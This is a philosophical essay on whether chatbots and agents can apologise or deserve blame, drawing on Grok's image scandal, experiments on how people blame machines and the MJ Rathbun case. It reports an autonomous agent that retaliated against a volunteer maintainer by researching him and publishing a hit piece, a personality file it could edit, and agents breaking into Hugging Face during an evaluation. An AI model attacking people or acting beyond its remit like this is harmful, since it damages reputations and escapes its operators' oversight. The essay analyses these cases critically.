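Techdirt argues that the first message wasn't a real apology because Grok could just as easily produce the opposite. That is a good reason not to treat the message as evidence of regret, but it doesn't prove there was none. An actor who is ashamed of an affair can still play both a remorseful husband and a shameless one. The user dictated the attitude in both of Grok's messages, so we can't tell from either what attitude Grok had, if it had any. We would learn more from what Grok wrote about the image when nobody had told it how to feel, just as Huang found steadier views in language models by varying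 the form of the question. But if Grok values nothing, it had no regret, because you can't regret something without minding that it happened.

The commitment is the weakest part, because "xAI is reviewing to prevent future issues" is a promise about somebody else's conduct. Techdirt cites a *Wired* count of at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or partly undressed that Grok published in under five minutes the following Tuesday. In mid-January X announced restrictions, including a block on such images of real people in places where they are illegal (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Reuters then had nine reporters test the chatbot, and Grok still produced sexualised images for 45 of their first 55 prompts (Malwarebytes, 2026).

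The company was more willing to condemn the images than to accept blame for them. Virginia and Oregon sued it and several related firms in November 2026. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) quotes the reply from xAI, by then a SpaceX subsidiary named SpaceXSI. The company called such material abhorrent, blamed "bad actors" for misusing the tool, and said it had acted promptly to tighten its protections. In January, according to Lawfare, Musk had blamed users and "adversarial hacking" and talked about fixing "the bug". Oregon's attorney general alleges instead that the company considered the missing safeguards "a feature, not a bug" (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). If he is right, Grok did not malfunction when it made the images, and the first message's claim that safeguards had failed was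 false.

### Blame as a message

People usually apologise in reply to a complaint, or because they expect one. Several philosophers think we can learn from this what blame is. Watson first claimed in a 1987 essay that holding people accountable means addressing demands to them. He called this moral address and described resentment as an early form of communication.

Michael McKenna compares blame to a turn in a conversation. Suppose the nurse's patient finds out what her colleague advised. That advice already meant, roughly, that the patient's claim to the truth didn't count. When the patient says "You had no right to hide that from me", he is answering it. The colleague can then offer an excuse, try to justify himself or apologise. A chatbot can produce sentences that fit any of these turns, but McKenna's comparison leaves open whether they are its contribution to the conversation or just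 text that suits the occasion.

Coleen Macnamara describes blame as a message meant to elicit uptake. For resentment, uptake means that the wrongdoer recognises the wrong, feels guilty and tries to make amends. Most resentment never reaches its target, but on this view it is still a message, just as an unsent letter is.

Stephen Darwall adds that to blame someone is to claim the standing to make demands of him. If someone is treading on your foot, you could tell him that it hurts, which gives anyone who dislikes pain a reason to want his foot moved. Or you could demand that he move it because the foot he is standing on is yours and he has no right to stand there. In making that demand, you presuppose that he can recognise your authority to make it and hold himself to it. A robot that moved off your foot whenever it detected the word "ouch" would not have recognised anyone's authority.

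These accounts explain why the comments under Grok's apology are odd. IBTimes UK's *Grok Issues Apologies After Generating Sexualised Images of Minors, Admitting 'Safeguard Failures'* quotes a user who told Grok that it was easy to apologise "as a non-sentient piece of code" that couldn't face consequences. The user addressed this complaint to Grok even though it implied that complaining to Grok was pointless. He may have meant it for everyone else on X.

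In *Rage Against the Machine*, published on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Elizabeth Cargile Williams proposes a stance towards machines between Strawson's objective attitude and full involvement with a person. We can feel manipulated by an app, or disturbed by ChatGPT's indifference to truth, and these reactions go beyond fear or a wish to manage the machine. Williams thinks they may be reasonable even if there is no real indifference there. But they don't make the machine responsible, because it can't contest our norms with us or set expectations for itself. This middle stance describes many people's feelings well. It is harder to see how a reaction to ill will can be fitting where there is none, unless we think of it as a reaction to a work of art, which is one of Williams's own comparisons.

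### Could a complaint get through?

A chatbot's reply depends on its weights, which are the numbers set by training, and on the text it is working from, which includes the conversation so far. If the patient reproaches a chatbot for advising silence, his complaint becomes part of that text and the next reply will probably be full of regret, but the weights don't change. As one user quoted by IBTimes UK put it, "tomorrow it will repeat it." Another nurse who opens a new conversation even a minute later may get the same bad advice.

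Forgetting doesn't by itself rule out uptake. A woman with severe amnesia may snap at her daughter, apologize when the girl cries, and remember nothing by supper. Her apology is sincere, even though she may do the same thing tomorrow, because she loved her daughter before the quarrel and still loves her after forgetting it. The complaint made her see that she had hurt someone she cares about. A complaint can't have that effect on a chatbot that values nothing, however long it keeps the text, because the chatbot doesn't care about anyone.

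This is also why saved memory makes less difference than we might expect. Some chatbots store notes about a user and add them to later conversations. A note that the patient was angry about the concealed dose could improve the advice he gets next month, but it would work in the same way as a note that he likes short answers or an instruction never to apologise.

Retraining goes further because it changes the weights, which affects every user. Altehenger and Menges describe two ways blame might change an AI system. In one, the system detects that people are blaming it and alerts a human supervisor, who decides whether they are right and adjusts its priorities. In the other, developers train the system on a large collection of blaming responses, and it then uses new ones to update itself.

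In the first case, it is the supervisor who takes in the message. In the second, a system that shifts with every complaint, fair or unfair, is influenced by blame without taking it up. If 1,000 people blame Grok for undressing women in photographs and 3,000 blame it for refusing to, and it simply learns to attract less blame, it will undress more women. A person can ask whether a complaint is justified, and may reject it. Björnsson and Hess's chemical company withdrew its apology when it learned that a competitor had polluted the river.

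Developers might fix this by having the system change only in response to complaints it classifies as justified. That may well be possible, since language models are good at listing moral considerations. Functionalists might then say that the system had begun to hold itself to a standard. But a system that values nothing would sort complaints as a spam filter sorts mail. Labeling a complaint "justified" would trigger an update, but the system wouldn't treat the justice of the complaint as a reason to do better.

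### Machines that can answer in part

Daniel Tigard is more hopeful. As Altehenger and Menges report, he suggests designing "technologically answerable" systems, which can explain their behaviour to their users. He also thinks that systems which learn from reward could change their behaviour in response to blame. Such a machine would do part of what we ask of a responsible person.

An explanation is worth having only if it depends on what really happened. Users demanded an answer from Grok, and "a failure in safeguards" sounds like one, but nothing suggests that Grok had examined the safeguards before writing the note. xAI's staff, by contrast, could inspect the software before they blamed the update in July. Altehenger and Menges doubt that language models can explain their decisions. They mention a possible remedy, an "ethical black box" that records how a system reaches its decisions,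 similar to an aircraft's flight recorder.

Such a record would be very useful to investigators, but it wouldn't make a machine answerable in Smith's sense, because Smith thinks we ask a wrongdoer to justify what they did. A flight recorder can show that the crew shut down the wrong engine, but we ask the pilot to justify that decision. Tigard's proposal gives us machines that can help to answer for an accident, but if they value nothing, somebody else has to provide the justification.

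### What blame would still do

In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges ask which good effects of blame would remain if its target were an AI system. If enough remain, they argue, we have some reason to blame AI systems, although other reasons may outweigh it. They don't try to settle whether such systems can be blameworthy. They have in mind systems with goals, like List's minimal agents, but we can also ask which good effects would remain if the system valued nothing.

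Blaming an AI system most clearly fails as retribution. Altehenger and Menges reject the idea that it is good in itself for the guilty to suffer, and they doubt that blame could make an AI system suffer. It probably feels no pain, and even if it has desires, blame is unlikely to frustrate them. A system that values nothing is a simpler case, because it has nothing it would mind losing.

Blame can still change a system's behaviour if there is some way for it to feed back into the system. Altehenger and Menges think machines might even respond better than people, since they don't suffer from weakness of will, and good programming could stop them from answering blame with blame. Grok's second message resembled this human habit of blaming back. But any other signal would work too: without anyone blaming the chip, Intel corrected the Pentium because of its own tests.

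Protest is more interesting because it doesn't need a listener. People protest against dictators who will never hear of it. Altehenger and Menges imagine a self-driving car that puts getting its passengers home quickly above the safety of pedestrians, and they say that pedestrians can stand up for themselves by protesting against those priorities. They can, but people also protest against laws. Someone who marches against an unjust tax does it to reach the people who passed the tax or could repeal it, not to blame the tax. If the car values nothing, protest against its priorities works the same way, and the pedestrians have every reason to protest, but their complaint is against whoever put the car on the road.

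Blame can also show whose side the blamer is on. If you angrily tell a colleague that his racist joke was out of order, the person he was joking about learns that you support them. Altehenger and Menges give the example of a robot waiter that serves white customers before others. A diner who rebuked it aloud would immediately show solidarity with the people it had ignored, even though the manufacturer is far away. This seems right, and it may be the best reason to rebuke a machine. The diner could send much the same signal by calling the manager over, if the restaurant has human staff.

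The remaining function on the list is starting conversations about right and wrong. Altehenger and Menges doubt that current chatbots can take part in these as people do, since they can't explain or justify their decisions and it is unclear whether they can ask for forgiveness. But we can talk to one another about what a machine did, just as people still discuss the crimes of slaveholders who died long ago. The slaveholders, though, could once have answered, and they treated others with contempt. When we discuss a machine that values nothing, the contempt we find will be that of other people, such as the users who sent Grok photographs of strangers.

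Altehenger and Menges add a sixth function, taken from Scanlon, who thinks that blaming someone means adjusting your relationship with them because of what they did. Their example is Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*. If Stevens became careless about the staff plan, his employer might give the job to someone else. If a program drew up the plan and began to do it badly, the employer would stop relying on it and order a new one. The two responses look alike from outside. But the employer might also feel let down by Stevens, who knew how much depended on the plan, and could forgive him later. With the program, the employer would only have to consider whether it works, as IBM did when it stopped shipping computers with the Pentium.

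### Is it still blame?

Much of what blame does would therefore survive. Whether we should still call it blame depends on how broadly we define the term. Altehenger and Menges define it as a reaction to something bad about someone or their behaviour, which includes even calmly unfriending a person online. Some treatment of machines fits that definition. If blame is moral address, the diner's rebuke is blame only in form, because the diner is speaking to the waiter for the benefit of the people at the next table.

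They also argue that we needn't worry much about blaming a machine that isn't blameworthy. Blaming the innocent is normally unfair because blame hurts them, and it doesn't hurt the machine. This answers the complaint about unfairness, but resentment would still not be fitting, since a system that values nothing doesn't show disregard for anyone. The diner can know this and still rebuke the robot, but she can't sincerely resent it while believing that it never slighted anyone.

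Blaming the machine can also do harm by drawing attention away from the people responsible. Altehenger and Menges accept this, but reply that sometimes no one is responsible, or the culprit isn't there when someone needs to speak up. Grok's case shows how easily the second reply can go wrong. xAI was absent only because it wouldn't answer questions, so reporters quoted its chatbot, which was always available. Accepting a substitute in a case like this rewards the culprit for choosing not to answer.

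### Training a model to own its mistakes

A developer could try to make its chatbot's apologies more reliable than Grok's. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the character it wants its Claude models to have. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to care about the consequences of its actions, take ownership of its mistakes and learn from them as a mature adult would, without tormenting itself.

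This ownership comes from training, but that is no reason to dismiss it, since many children whose parents make them say sorry come to mean it. What matters is whether the apology matches the model's other behavior. We could check whether the model reports mistakes nobody has noticed, declines blame for things it didn't do, and works to repair the damage after the user has stopped complaining. We could have learned little about any of this from Grok's first message, because a user had asked for it and supplied the tone.

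A model could pass all these checks and be much safer to work with than one that hides its errors. The nurse would prefer a chatbot that told her "I was wrong about the patient" before he got hurt. But Anthropic's document pairs owning mistakes with caring about consequences, and training might produce only the habit of owning mistakes. The model's apologies would then be accurate and very welcome error reports in the first person. If training also made the model care about consequences, it would no longer be a system that values nothing, and its apology might be a real one.

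## The agent that attacked a volunteer programmer

Grok apologised because a user asked it to. In February 2026, another AI system publicly attacked a stranger, probably without anyone ordering it to, and then apologised to him.

The stranger was Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. People download it about 130 million times a month. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a series of blog posts, that coding agents were swamping the project with poor contributions, so the maintainers had begun to require that a human take part in any new code and understand it. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running commands and publishing web pages. On 11 February an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change to make a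 few lines of matplotlib run faster, and Shambaugh turned it down as a routine matter.

Within about two hours of proposing the change, the agent had searched through Shambaugh's past work and published an article of roughly 1,100 words about him. The article called him prejudiced and insecure, said he was protecting "his little fiefdom", and stressed that the project had accepted a 25% speed-up from him but refused a 36% speed-up from an AI. A second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), described the article as a "counterattack" and drew lessons including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back".

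The article left out the reason for the refusal, which was that Shambaugh had reserved the change for a beginner to learn from. He had found the possible improvement himself, measured it and written it up, which took him longer than making the change would have. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile to accept the change from anyone. The agent apologised, but the article stayed online, and the agent went on offering code to other projects.

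### Who was behind it?

Six days after the article appeared, the agent's operator came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a free program for running agents on one's own computer. The operator had told it to find bugs, fix them and blog about its work, and mostly sent it messages of a few words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". In the statement, which Shambaugh reproduces, the operator denies telling the agent to attack him and denies reading the article before it went up. One line says "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but it stands between two denials, so the operator probably left out a "not".

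The operator also shared SOUL.md, the OpenClaw file that set the agent's personality. It opens with "Your a scientific programming God!" and later includes the line "Don't stand down". "Don't be an asshole" is listed as the only real rule, and the file also includes an invitation for the agent to revise it as it learns. The operator could not say when "Don't stand down" was added, so the agent may have written that line itself. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file is. It contains none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

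Shambaugh gives odds of 75% that the agent acted without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an agent. His main evidence against an impostor is that the account was active day and night for 59 hours. Shambaugh found that the article came eight hours into this stretch. But the activity record does much less to rule out direction by the operator, who could have sent a single message in the eighth hour and left the agent running. To separate those two possibilities, he relies largely on the operator's own account of events, and on the apology and the lack of further attacks, which don't suggest a troll. Nobody has published a log of the messages. His 75% estimate is sensible, but the records alone couldn't support it.

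Shambaugh thinks it matters little which of these happened, because harassment has become easy and hard to trace in any case. He is right about the danger, but the difference matters for blame, because a person who orders an attack shows malice, while a person who never looks at what their agent is doing shows carelessness.

### Five reactions

Shambaugh and his readers responded to the episode in at least five ways. Some of these responses are reactive attitudes in Strawson's sense, and others are compatible with seeing the agent as a thing to manage.

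| Reaction | Kind of attitude | What would make it fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Amusement at the agent | Compatible with the objective attitude | The episode really is absurd |
| Fear of such agents | Compatible with the objective attitude | They really are dangerous |
| Anger at the agent | Reactive | It showed Shambaugh ill will or disregard |
| Anger at the operator | Reactive | The operator wanted the attack, or didn't care what the agent did to people |
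| Sympathy for the agent | Objective if it is pity, reactive if it is indignation on the agent's behalf | Things can go badly for the agent, or Shambaugh wronged it |

Shambaugh called the sight of young AI agents getting angry "funny, almost endearing". The agent had used the language of discrimination and rights in a dispute over saving seven millionths of a second, which is funny whether or not it felt anything.

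Shambaugh went on to say that the appropriate response is "terror". People can fear an agent that meant no harm, just as they can fear a landslide. Shambaugh was unusually well prepared, since he knew how such agents work and had long been careful about what he put online. But he worried about people with real secrets, and about employers who might ask a chatbot to assess an applicant and get the article's version of events. About a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog. That figure is only his impression, but it is enough to show that such an article can damage someone's reputation. Terror seems excessive for this one article, though it is more reasonable given the prospect of thousands of them.

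Anger at the agent is harder to justify. If the agent valued nothing, it showed Shambaugh no ill will, and its talk of fighting back was only the kind of text people write when they feel wronged. The target of the anger is also unclear. The operator had switched between several models from different companies so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. The model that wrote the apology may not have been the model that wrote the attack. Only a set of files, a blog and some accounts lasted throughout. This resembles an office where a new clerk arrives each morning and reads the previous clerk's notes, although a clerk could be sorry and an agent that valued nothing could not.

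Some readers took the agent's side. One called such agents victims. Another saw "a conscious mind having feelings" and praised the agent for taking responsibility after an outburst. Pity would be fitting only if things could go badly for the agent, and they can't go badly for something that cares about nothing and feels nothing. Indignation on its behalf would be misplaced even if the agent had been deeply hurt, because Shambaugh hadn't wronged it. He had set the task aside for beginners, and an experienced human programmer whom he turned away for that reason would have had no grounds for calling him a bigot either.

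Anger at the operator is the most likely to be fitting. In the account Shambaugh considers most likely, the operator gave an agent the means to publish anything about anybody, told it not to ask first, and paid little attention. A reader of Shambaugh's blog compared this to leaving a gun where a monkey could find it. That is a little harsh for the first few days, since OpenClaw was only about two weeks old and Shambaugh knew of no earlier attack of this kind. An ordinary hobbyist might not have foreseen it. But the operator then learned that people were objecting to the agent's conduct, told it "you should act more professional", and left it running for six days. By then the operator almost certainly saw the risk, and letting the agent continue showed little concern for whoever it might attack next.

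If the operator ordered the article, the operator did something worse, and anger at them is fitting for that reason. If there was no agent, anyone angry at "MJ Rathbun" was angry at a person without knowing it. So on each of Shambaugh's three possibilities, a human being deserves some resentment, although we can't tell how much.

### A character read from a file

One might argue that the agent only played the part it was given. Shambaugh says the file defined who the agent was and what it believed, and that the agent then acted out the role. People don't choose what forms them either, and we sometimes think we should blame someone less if they had a terrible upbringing.

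Watson discussed the best-known case of this kind in *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil*, the 1987 essay that describes blame as moral address. In 1978 Robert Harris murdered two sixteen-year-old boys in California because he wanted their car for a bank robbery, and afterwards he ate what was left of their hamburgers. Readers are usually appalled, and then they learn about his childhood. His father caned him, and once loaded a gun and told him to run. His mother came to resent him and left him behind when he was fourteen. Other children mocked his speech, and he spent most of his early teens in youth prisons.

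Watson observed that this history doesn't work as an ordinary excuse, because it explains Harris's cruelty without making it any less cruel or showing that he meant no harm. We are outraged by the man and feel sorry for the boy he had been, and neither response cancels the other. Watson added that we might have become just as vile if we had grown up as Harris did. That possibility makes it harder to feel superior to him, but it doesn't settle whether he was responsible.

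None of this helps the agent. We pity Harris partly because other people hurt him as a child and he might have turned out differently, but there was no earlier Rathbun for the file to damage. The file also isn't really like a childhood. Harris's father was long gone from his life by 1978, while the agent reads its file at the start of every session. The file is more like a description of the agent's present character, or a set of standing orders, than an account of how it came to be that way.

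Neither a combative character nor an order to be combative would exempt a person from blame. A salesman's combative character doesn't excuse him for humiliating a customer. If his manager ordered him to be combative, we blame the manager as well, but we still expect the salesman to have objected, because he can see what the order will do to the customer and can care about it. So if the agent is exempt, it is because it had no concern of its own that could have conflicted with its instructions, not because somebody told it who to be.

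The file also forbade the agent to be an asshole, and someone might argue that this gave it a standard to set against the file's more aggressive lines. By that rule the article was a malfunction, although the agent did roughly what "Don't stand down" asked. Still, two conflicting sentences in a file are not a conflict of conscience like that of a person who wants both to be fair and to win, and who may feel bad about whichever she gives up.

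Watson's essay also raised a problem for anyone who thinks of blame as a message. If only members of the moral community are responsible, extreme evil seems to exempt the evildoer, which the philosopher Robert H. Wallace describes as a disturbing consequence of Strawson's theory. Harris appeared to have completely rejected that community, so perhaps nobody could reach him with a moral demand. Yet most people think this made him worse rather than innocent.

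The agent was in one way much easier to reach than Harris, because it answered complaints politely within hours and apologised in the right words. But as Grok's apologies showed, such replies may mean little. Harris could at least understand what he was rejecting, since people had once treated him with contempt and he had minded it.

### Is anyone responsible when a machine surprises its makers?

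If the agent is exempt and its operator did not foresee the article, perhaps nobody is to blame for it. Matthias (2004) named this possibility in *The responsibility gap*. He argued that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. With ordinary products, the manufacturer passes control to the user along with the instructions. You are responsible if you burn your house down with a candle that works normally, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

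Matthias thought learning machines break this arrangement. Suppose an office lift learns from the building's traffic how to reduce waiting times, and one day it leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour and she misses an important meeting. The lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory, and nobody could have predicted that it would strand her. Some systems have to learn by trial and error while they work, so their mistakes are part of the design rather than a sign of bad workmanship. Matthias concluded that, for a growing number of machine actions, no one has enough control to be held responsible.

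Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and looked for someone to hold responsible:

- The programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent, because an autonomous system can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares them to the parents of grown-up children.
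- The commanding officer is not responsible if the aircraft really chose its own target.
- The aircraft is not responsible, because holding it responsible would require that we could punish it, and it can't suffer.

Sparrow thought we owe it to our enemies that somebody can be held responsible for their deaths. He therefore concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, not that we should blame the machine anyway.

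Sparrow concludes too quickly that someone who doesn't control an act isn't responsible for it. He accepts that an officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible if a shell lands in the wrong place, because the officer accepted that risk. An officer who sends out an aircraft that may choose the wrong target has accepted a risk too. Sparrow replies that this treats a smart weapon like a dumb one, and that the aircraft's autonomy is more than unpredictability. But even if it is, the officer chose to let the aircraft decide.

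When child soldiers kill civilians, the adults who armed them and sent them out are surely responsible, and more so because they put the decision in the hands of children. Sparrow, who draws the comparison with child soldiers himself, says nobody is responsible for those deaths, because the children can make decisions that their commanders don't control, yet are too young to be fully responsible. Like those adults, MJ Rathbun's operator handed over the decision, though on a far smaller scale. The operator lacked control over the article mainly because they had told the agent to stop asking.

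In a comment that Shambaugh quotes, the agent's account argued for a gap in responsibility. It claimed that a boss can retrain or dismiss a subordinate, while an operator can do little except add a note to the agent's instructions. This is false, because the operator could have switched the agent off at any time. The account also claimed that a boss who tells an employee not to do something again bears less responsibility than one who urged restraint beforehand. This is backwards, because the boss who gave no warning is more responsible.

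There may still be real gaps in responsibility. A careful operator might write a gentle file, require approval for anything that mentions a person, and test the agent for months, and the agent might still publish an attack because of a freak software fault. In that case, perhaps neither the operator nor anybody else would deserve blame. Matthias himself describes similar harms that involve no learning, such as a Mars rover falling into a hole during a sandstorm through no fault of the technician. We call these accidents and usually accept that there is nobody to resent.

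### What exempting the machine leaves in place

Tollon argues that AI systems don't undermine our practice of holding people responsible. When we take the objective attitude towards a machine, we exclude it from the practice but continue to hold each other responsible. He admits that this may be unsatisfying. If a driverless car hits someone, bystanders may be angry at the driver, then discover that there isn't one and that their anger has no fitting target.

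News coverage of the matplotlib affair illustrates his claim. The news site Ars Technica published an article containing quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The reporter apologised and took responsibility, and the site withdrew the article. More than 1,300 people commented on the site's statement, and Shambaugh remarks that they understood whom to be unhappy with. The reporter still had a duty to check what he published, even though the tool had contributed to the error.

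But Tollon's argument doesn't show that there will always be such a person. He sets aside whether gaps exist in the strict sense, and the practice of blaming people can survive cases in which there is nobody to blame. Oimann and Tollon later suggested in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that much of the debate about gaps repeats an older one about how important the reactive attitudes are to responsibility. That seems right. Someone who thinks responsibility is mainly about control will find gaps wherever machines are unpredictable, while someone who starts from resentment will ask whether anybody showed disregard, which people often do by not bothering to control a machine.

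Tollon also borrows Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We don't blame the driver, but we expect him to feel terrible and to want to do something for the family, in a way we don't expect of a bystander. The careful operator in the imagined case should feel something like this. MJ Rathbun's actual operator had more reason to feel this way, and offered what Shambaugh calls a half-hearted apology.

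### Who has to pay

Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of his article, which makes the gap look wider than it is. The law can make people pay for harm they couldn't control and don't deserve blame for, as it would under the strict liability that List proposed.

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, rules out one argument from the gap. In lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI, a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI may not argue in defence that it caused the harm autonomously. Other defences remain available, and the law expressly allows evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and how far other people were at fault. The maker of Matthias's lift therefore could not escape a claim by arguing that the lift had acted autonomously. The maker could still argue that no reasonable engineer would have foreseen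 the problem, which is a large part of what Matthias had in mind.

Foreseeability is also at issue in a much bigger case. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. A court can rule on that claim without asking whether the agents bore anyone ill will.

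A person can also deserve blame without being legally liable. Much of what the agent wrote about Shambaugh's insecurity would probably count as opinion, which American defamation law protects, so its operator might owe him nothing. Shambaugh could still fittingly resent the operator. Nearly twenty years after his article, Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules. He was complaining about people who escape responsibility, which is a different problem from nobody being responsible.

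MJ Rathbun's operator has escaped accountability by staying anonymous. Shambaugh wants laws that would make agents identifiable and their operators traceable and liable. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the agent's account has since become inactive. He has found clues to where the operator lives but won't publish them, because he doesn't think a witch hunt would do any good.

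## Experiments on how people blame machines

Shambaugh's readers disagreed about whether to blame the agent that attacked him. An American jury could not have assigned it any fault, because the law recognises only people and organisations as parties to a lawsuit. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how jurors reassign the share of blame they would have liked to give a machine. In their experiment, 199 Americans acted as mock jurors in cases of accidental harm.

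### What became of the machine's share

Each juror judged two of four invented cases:

- a couple fall for a fake kidnapping that uses a cloned voice;
- a man with kidney problems follows a weight-loss plan that a friend got from an AI system;
- an AI system leaks an author's unpublished manuscript after an editor has used the system to work on it;
- an AI system deletes business files from a shared server whose manager had ignored advice to make backups.

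The jurors first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system, and the system itself. Nguyen and colleagues then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and the jurors divided the fault again among the other three. In the last round, the jurors learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, but this changed few verdicts.

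About 36% of the jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one case. They did so much more often for the manuscript (40%) and the deleted files (37%) than for the kidnapping (16%) or the diet (10%). Three jurors who began with the same division of fault for the manuscript show how differently people dealt with the machine's share:

| | Author (victim) | Deployer | Editor (user) | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
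| All three jurors, first round | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror, second round | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second juror, second round | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third juror, second round | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror moved the AI's whole share to the deployer. The second scaled up everyone's share in proportion. The third more than doubled the author's share, which in a real trial would have reduced the author's compensation.

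Nguyen and colleagues say that blame "leaks" when some of the machine's share ends up with the victim or the user. Blame leaked in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had faulted the AI (73%), on the assumption that the deployer should take on the machine's whole share, as an employer does for an employee. It leaked in 26 of 95 (27%) on the assumption that everyone else's share should rise in proportion.

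The lower figure is the safer guide. Using the higher one means assuming that a deployer should answer for everything its system does, yet about a quarter of the 97 verdicts came from the kidnapping and diet cases, where the researchers gave the deployer no part in causing the harm. Even the 27% may partly reflect people changing their minds, because no comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI available to blame both times.

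The jurors had also learned a special sense of "fault". An act counted as a fault if a party taking reasonable care would not have done it, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and such acts foreseeably lead to such harm. If a system that values nothing deletes files without asking, its act can meet all three conditions. One juror assigned 65% of the fault to the AI for doing that, and could have done so without resenting it.

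### A human, a company and a robot

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) asked 513 American participants about blame in the ordinary sense. Participants read about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot "who can take his own decisions". Jarvis either knew about the pollution or did not. Then either a dry season left many people ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered.

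Participants rated how wrong the act was and how much blame Jarvis deserved, both from 1 to 7. What Jarvis knew affected both ratings by far the most. Participants blamed the company about as much as the human, and the robot somewhat less.

Participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. The difference was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution, and not significant when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer suspect that when someone is hurt, people look for a human who is really responsible. If so, many people who blame a robot when nobody is hurt don't fully mean it.

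People who say that a robot "knew" something may only be speaking figuratively. To test this, Stuart and Kneer asked how far participants agreed that the robot Jarvis knew, "knew" (in quotation marks), had information, or was aware. Participants didn't favour the more cautious wordings for the robot. But the story had already said that Jarvis knew, and someone who thinks robots know things only figuratively could agree with all four statements. No one asked participants whether the robot was to "blame" in quotation marks.

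### Punishing something that is hardly aware

In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2020), 3,315 Americans judged an AI program, a robot or a human who had caused harm in medicine or war. Their average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 3, were:

| | AI programs and robots | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Deserved punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
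| Awareness of the act | 0.54 | 1.92 |

Participants wanted some punishment for machines that they considered barely aware of what they had done. On average, they doubted that punishing a machine would deter it or achieve retribution, and they opposed letting machines own assets that a court could take away.

Lima and colleagues call this a contradiction, but it needn't be one if "punishment" includes retraining, since participants thought machines could learn from their mistakes. Wanting to retrain a machine is part of Strawson's objective attitude. But participants who expected machines to reform were no more eager to punish them than anyone else, while those who expected retribution or deterrence were. So the wish to retrain machines probably doesn't explain much of the wish to punish them.

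*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments on bail decisions, each with about 200 people, that distinguished eight senses of responsibility. Participants blamed human judges and AI programs about equally, and neither very much, but attributed more authority and more duties to the humans. They agreed most strongly that the human or program that made or advised on the decision should justify it. This resembles answerability, but some participants may only have wanted a program whose workings a defendant's lawyer could check.

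### A robot with a dog

People blame a machine more when they see a mind in it. Joo (2024) tested this in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* by telling some participants that the AI in a story was a tall 30-year-old who liked hiking and coffee and had a dog. Others read about the same AI without these details. The description raised ratings of the AI's fault from 2.4 to 3.0 on a seven-point scale. Both groups rated the fault of the programmers and the company at around 6.

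The effect is small, and it is unclear how participants interpreted a vaccine-distribution program described as having a dog. Even those who read that description rated the AI very low on emotions and personality, so they may have been playing along with a story.

Behaviour can have a similar effect. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* cites an experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people gave an autonomous robot more blame or credit, even when its autonomy had not directly contributed to the result. In the mock-jury experiment, however, jurors who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they used every day were not clearly more likely to blame the AI in the case. This doesn't conflict with Joo's result, because Joo changed the AI in the story, whereas Nguyen and colleagues asked about AI in general.

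### What "the robot is to blame" can mean

A driver who skids may say the ice was to blame, meaning only that it caused the crash. Someone who says a robot was to blame may also mean only that it caused the harm, or may be speaking figuratively, making a moral judgement, or expressing anger.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) did the most to separate causation from blame. Participants read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts, then rated each party's causal role and blame on separate scales from 0 to 100.

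| | AI: cause | AI: blame | User: cause | User: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to hack | 62 | 47 | 82 | 87 |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose to hack | 80 | 74 | 51 | 50 |

When the AI was following orders, people rated it higher for causing the theft than for deserving blame, so they don't simply use "blame" to mean "cause". When Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a human chose to hack, the human's blame rose to 94, compared with 74 for the AI when it had made the same choice.

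The experiments provide much less evidence about anger. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, call their participants' answers "reactive attitudes", but they asked participants to rate from 0 to 6 how much blame each party deserved, and did not define "blame". Joo says explicitly that the ratings concern a judgement of responsibility, not anger or hostility. On any of these scales, a furious participant could give the same rating as one who calmly thought the machine was at fault.

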